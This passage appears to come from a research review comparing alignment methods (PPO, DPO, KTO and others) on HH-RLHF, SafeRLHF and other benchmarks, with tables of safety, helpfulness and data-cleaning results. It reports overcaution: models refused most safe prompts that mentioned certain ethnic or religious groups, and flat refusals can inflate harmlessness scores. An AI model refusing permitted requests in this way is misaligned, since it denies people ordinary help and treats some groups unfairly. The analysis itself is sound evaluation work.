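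Refusal rates depended on which group a prompt mentioned. Chehbouni and colleagues put each identity term into the same 25 safe prompts. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of the versions with "African American" and 88% of those with "Hispanic", but only 30% with "young" and 20% with "older". Terms like "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the attack data, while "old" and "young" are more common in the helpful data, so the models may have learned to treat mentions of some groups as a sign of an attack.

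Filtering out only about 4% of the training pairs lowered refusals for almost every term, which supports that explanation. But it didn't make the models much better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. The last column of the table rises slightly for OPT and falls for the other two models, so filtering mostly made them refuse safe and unsafe prompts alike less often. An average reward on HH-RLHF prompts probably wouldn't reveal any of these differences between groups.

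### Why one average hides the trade-off

Bai and colleagues trained some reward models only on helpfulness comparisons and others only on harmlessness comparisons. When tested on the other kind, their accuracy was far below 50%. A model trained only on helpfulness tends to score the more harmful reply to an adversarial prompt higher, and a model trained only on harmlessness tends to score the less useful reply to an ordinary question higher. A reward model trained on both has to distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

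Larger reward models are better at learning helpfulness and harmlessness together. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% for a 52-billion-parameter one.

Even a reward model that manages this perfectly leaves a problem with the average. On the full test set, 27% of the prompts are attacks. If training raises the score on attacks by $h$ and lowers it on helpful prompts by $l$, the average changes by

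$$0.27h - 0.73l,$$

so it rises whenever $h$ is more than 2.7 times $l$. A policy that gained 3 points on attacks and lost 1 point on everything else would improve its average by 0.08, although its answers got worse on nearly three-quarters of the prompts. On a test set with equal numbers of each kind, the same policy would appear to improve by a full point.

A model can make large gains on attack prompts just by refusing flatly. Bai and colleagues preferred a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the person out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation". The attack data contains so few examples of this that a reward model has little basis for scoring it above a flat refusal. PRO's large lead on the harmless subset could therefore come from better refusals, more evasive ones or a mix of both.

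### When helpfulness and safety get separate scores

Xu and colleagues ran a second comparison on SafeRLHF, a dataset in which experts labelled each pair of answers separately for helpfulness and safety. For training, they merged the two labels into one preference, choosing the more helpful answer if both were safe and the safer answer otherwise. Two models not used in training then scored helpfulness and harm separately. The helpfulness scores below are relative to Beaver, a model that the dataset's creators released. Lower harm scores are better.

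| Training (Llama-2-7B) | Helpfulness | Harm | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −2.12 | 0.00 | 52.1% |
| DPO | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9% |
| PPO | +1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |

Iterative DPO has a slightly higher safety rate than PPO, as it did with the original LLaMA (100.0% to 98.6%). But its helpfulness score is 4.65 points lower than PPO's. If the helpfulness model's scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, PPO's answers would be preferred 99% of the time. Both forms of DPO made the model far safer but less helpful than SFT did.

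The training data accounts for part of this. The DPO figures in the table match those of a version Xu and colleagues trained without the pairs in which both answers were safe. Those are the only pairs whose merged label depends on helpfulness, so this version had almost no data from which to learn helpfulness. Another version kept those pairs and dropped only the ones in which both answers were unsafe. It scored +2.46 on helpfulness, above PPO, but only 80.8% of its answers were safe.

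Iterative DPO is a fairer comparison for PPO because it trained on fresh answers. Over four rounds, its safety rate rose from 86.7% to 99.9%, while its helpfulness score stayed between −3.3 and −2.9. PPO scored even higher on helpfulness, at +4.47, when it started from a model fine-tuned on the dataset's safe answers. PPO's advantage in this experiment is therefore probably real.

On HH-RLHF, the same researchers gave each method one reward score, and PPO scored 4 points higher than iterative DPO on a 100-point scale. Readers can't tell from these scores whether PPO was more helpful, less harmful or both.

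### Five measures instead of one

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) compared methods on factuality, safety, conciseness, diversity and "proactivity" (whether a refusal also offers a constructive alternative). They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on general instructions, then trained it on a mixture of general and safety preferences that did not include HH-RLHF. The methods included KTO, which learns from single answers marked as desirable or undesirable, and best-of-16 sampling with PPO's reward model.

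A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged each answer against a reference. People agreed with its safety verdicts 98.4% of the time and with its proactivity verdicts 84.8%. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model answered on three test sets. The first set came from the same source as the training data. The last two columns show how often each model's answers to general instructions from a new source were at least as factual or concise as the reference.

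| Method | Harmful, familiar source | Harmful, BeaverTails | Harmful, DataAdvisor | Factual | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% | 60.5% | 48.7% |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% | 62.6% | 33.5% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% | 62.1% | 44.1% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% | 66.9% | 31.9% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% | 58.9% | 56.1% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 66.2% | 25.6% |

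On the familiar source, all five methods look fairly safe, and KTO is slightly ahead of PPO. On DataAdvisor, KTO answered 34% of the harmful requests and PPO answered 2%. Best-of-16 went from 8% to 74%. A test on held-out HH-RLHF prompts is also a test on a familiar source, so a small difference there could hide a large one elsewhere. (SFT's figures come from a model with no safety data, which makes it an unusually weak baseline.)

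The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. DPO was the safest method on two of the three sets and had the highest proactivity on BeaverTails, at 63% compared with PPO's 46%. But it was also the least concise, and Janiak and colleagues link its proactivity to its long answers. PPO was the most concise but scored slightly below SFT on factuality. A ranking by a single reward score, such as Xu and colleagues' ranking of PPO above DPO on HH-RLHF, can't show these differences.

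Differences in diversity were small. Janiak and colleagues conclude that every trained method except ORPO gave less varied answers than SFT, as measured by similarity in meaning. At the higher sampling temperature, DPO and KTO gave less varied answers on all four test sets, but PPO did so on only two.

False refusals stayed below 6% for every method. This is consistent with the much higher XSTest figures, because the prompts here were ordinary instructions rather than safe requests chosen to sound dangerous. During tuning, false refusals rose steeply once PPO's KL divergence exceeded 6. Janiak and colleagues therefore kept it below that point, but a developer who watched only the reward might have kept training.

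### Whether cleaner data changes the order of the methods

Researchers who use HH-RLHF to test algorithms can reasonably reply that they don't need perfect data, because if every method trains on the same flawed pairs, the better algorithm should still score higher. The dataset is also public, large and familiar, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* calls it "a standard benchmark for alignment research".

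The argument works for random errors. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels were reversed at random, a true preference of $P$ would show up in the data as

$$\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)P.$$

With 25% of labels reversed, a 70% preference looks like 60%, and with 39% reversed it looks like 54%. The better answer still wins more often than not, and 160,800 pairs are enough to average out a lot of noise. Bai and colleagues' reward model also provides direct evidence that the labels contain a real signal. It picked the right answer in 86% of a separate set of comparisons on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Another team reported an average human score of 75% on the same set.

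Yeh and Li (2025) test this more directly in *Clean First, Align Later*. They tried 13 ways to clean preference data, using an AI judge, reward models, or simple rules about the prompts and answers. They then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned version and scored the results with a held-out reward model. On HH-RLHF, DPO reached an average reward of 6.00 with the original data, and eight of the 13 methods raised it. The best, VoteMaj-R, removes a pair if most of six public reward models prefer the rejected answer, and it raised the average to 7.29. The worst lowered it to 3.97.

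Removing doubtful pairs worked better than flipping their labels in four of the five cases where Yeh and Li tried both. One of their flipping methods, which closely resembles the one used in the *RLTHF* experiments, lowered the reward to 5.25, so the two studies have conflicting results on whether flipping helps. The audit suggests one reason it might not. When both answers in a pair are harmful, swapping their labels still leaves a harmful answer marked as chosen.

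Yeh and Li also trained seven other algorithms on the original data and on two cleaned versions. The second version, Tag-Cmp, keeps only the 6,000 most complex prompts. The table gives the average reward on HH-RLHF, with each algorithm's rank in brackets.

| Algorithm | Original data | VoteMaj-R | Tag-Cmp |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.00 (1) | 7.29 (1) | 6.72 (2) |
| IPO | 5.57 (2) | 6.50 (3) | 6.83 (1) |
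| SLiC | 5.48 (3) | 6.77 (2) | 5.87 (4) |
| CPO | 5.31 (4) | 6.20 (4) | 6.72 (3) |
| AOT | 4.88 (5) | 6.19 (5) | 5.11 (6) |
| ORPO | 4.84 (6) | 5.15 (7) | 5.12 (5) |
| KTO | 4.69 (7) | 5.05 (8) | 4.05 (8) |
| rDPO | 4.24 (8) | 5.39 (6) | 4.95 (7) |

The ranking of the algorithms is fairly stable. The same four lead in every column, and the rank correlation between the original data and each cleaned version is 0.90. This is a good reason to use the dataset to separate strong algorithms from weak ones.

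A high score is much weaker evidence when the lead is small. When Yeh and Li increased the share of pairs removed by one cleaning method from 10% to 40%, DPO's reward went from 6.14 to 5.93, then 6.33, then 6.06. These swings of up to 0.4 show no steady trend, so they may be mostly noise. The gaps between IPO, SLiC and CPO on the original data are smaller, at 0.26 or less. The choice of data can also matter more than the choice of algorithm. Four other algorithms scored higher on the VoteMaj-R data than DPO did on the original data.

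The size of these gains is also uncertain. Reward models chose the pairs for VoteMaj-R and another reward model scored the result, so shared preferences could inflate the improvement. Tag-Cmp also raised DPO's score without using a reward model to select data, so shared preferences are less likely to explain everything. GPT-4o judged the cleaned DPO model at least as good as the original on 70.5% of 200 prompts, but that figure includes ties, so two equally good models would also score above 50%.

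The flaws in the data affect some methods more than others. VoteMaj-R raised ORPO's reward by 0.31 and AOT's by 1.31. The imbalance could be greater in comparisons with SFT, because most of the answers SFT imitates on the attack prompts are poor. A method may therefore beat SFT on HH-RLHF partly because SFT learned from those poor answers. In the PRO experiments, SFT improved greatly once its training data included ChatGPT's answers.

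The defence also doesn't cover safety. The stable ranking in Yeh and Li's experiment is based on one reward score, and a model that apologizes to anyone who mentions a minority group could score well on it.
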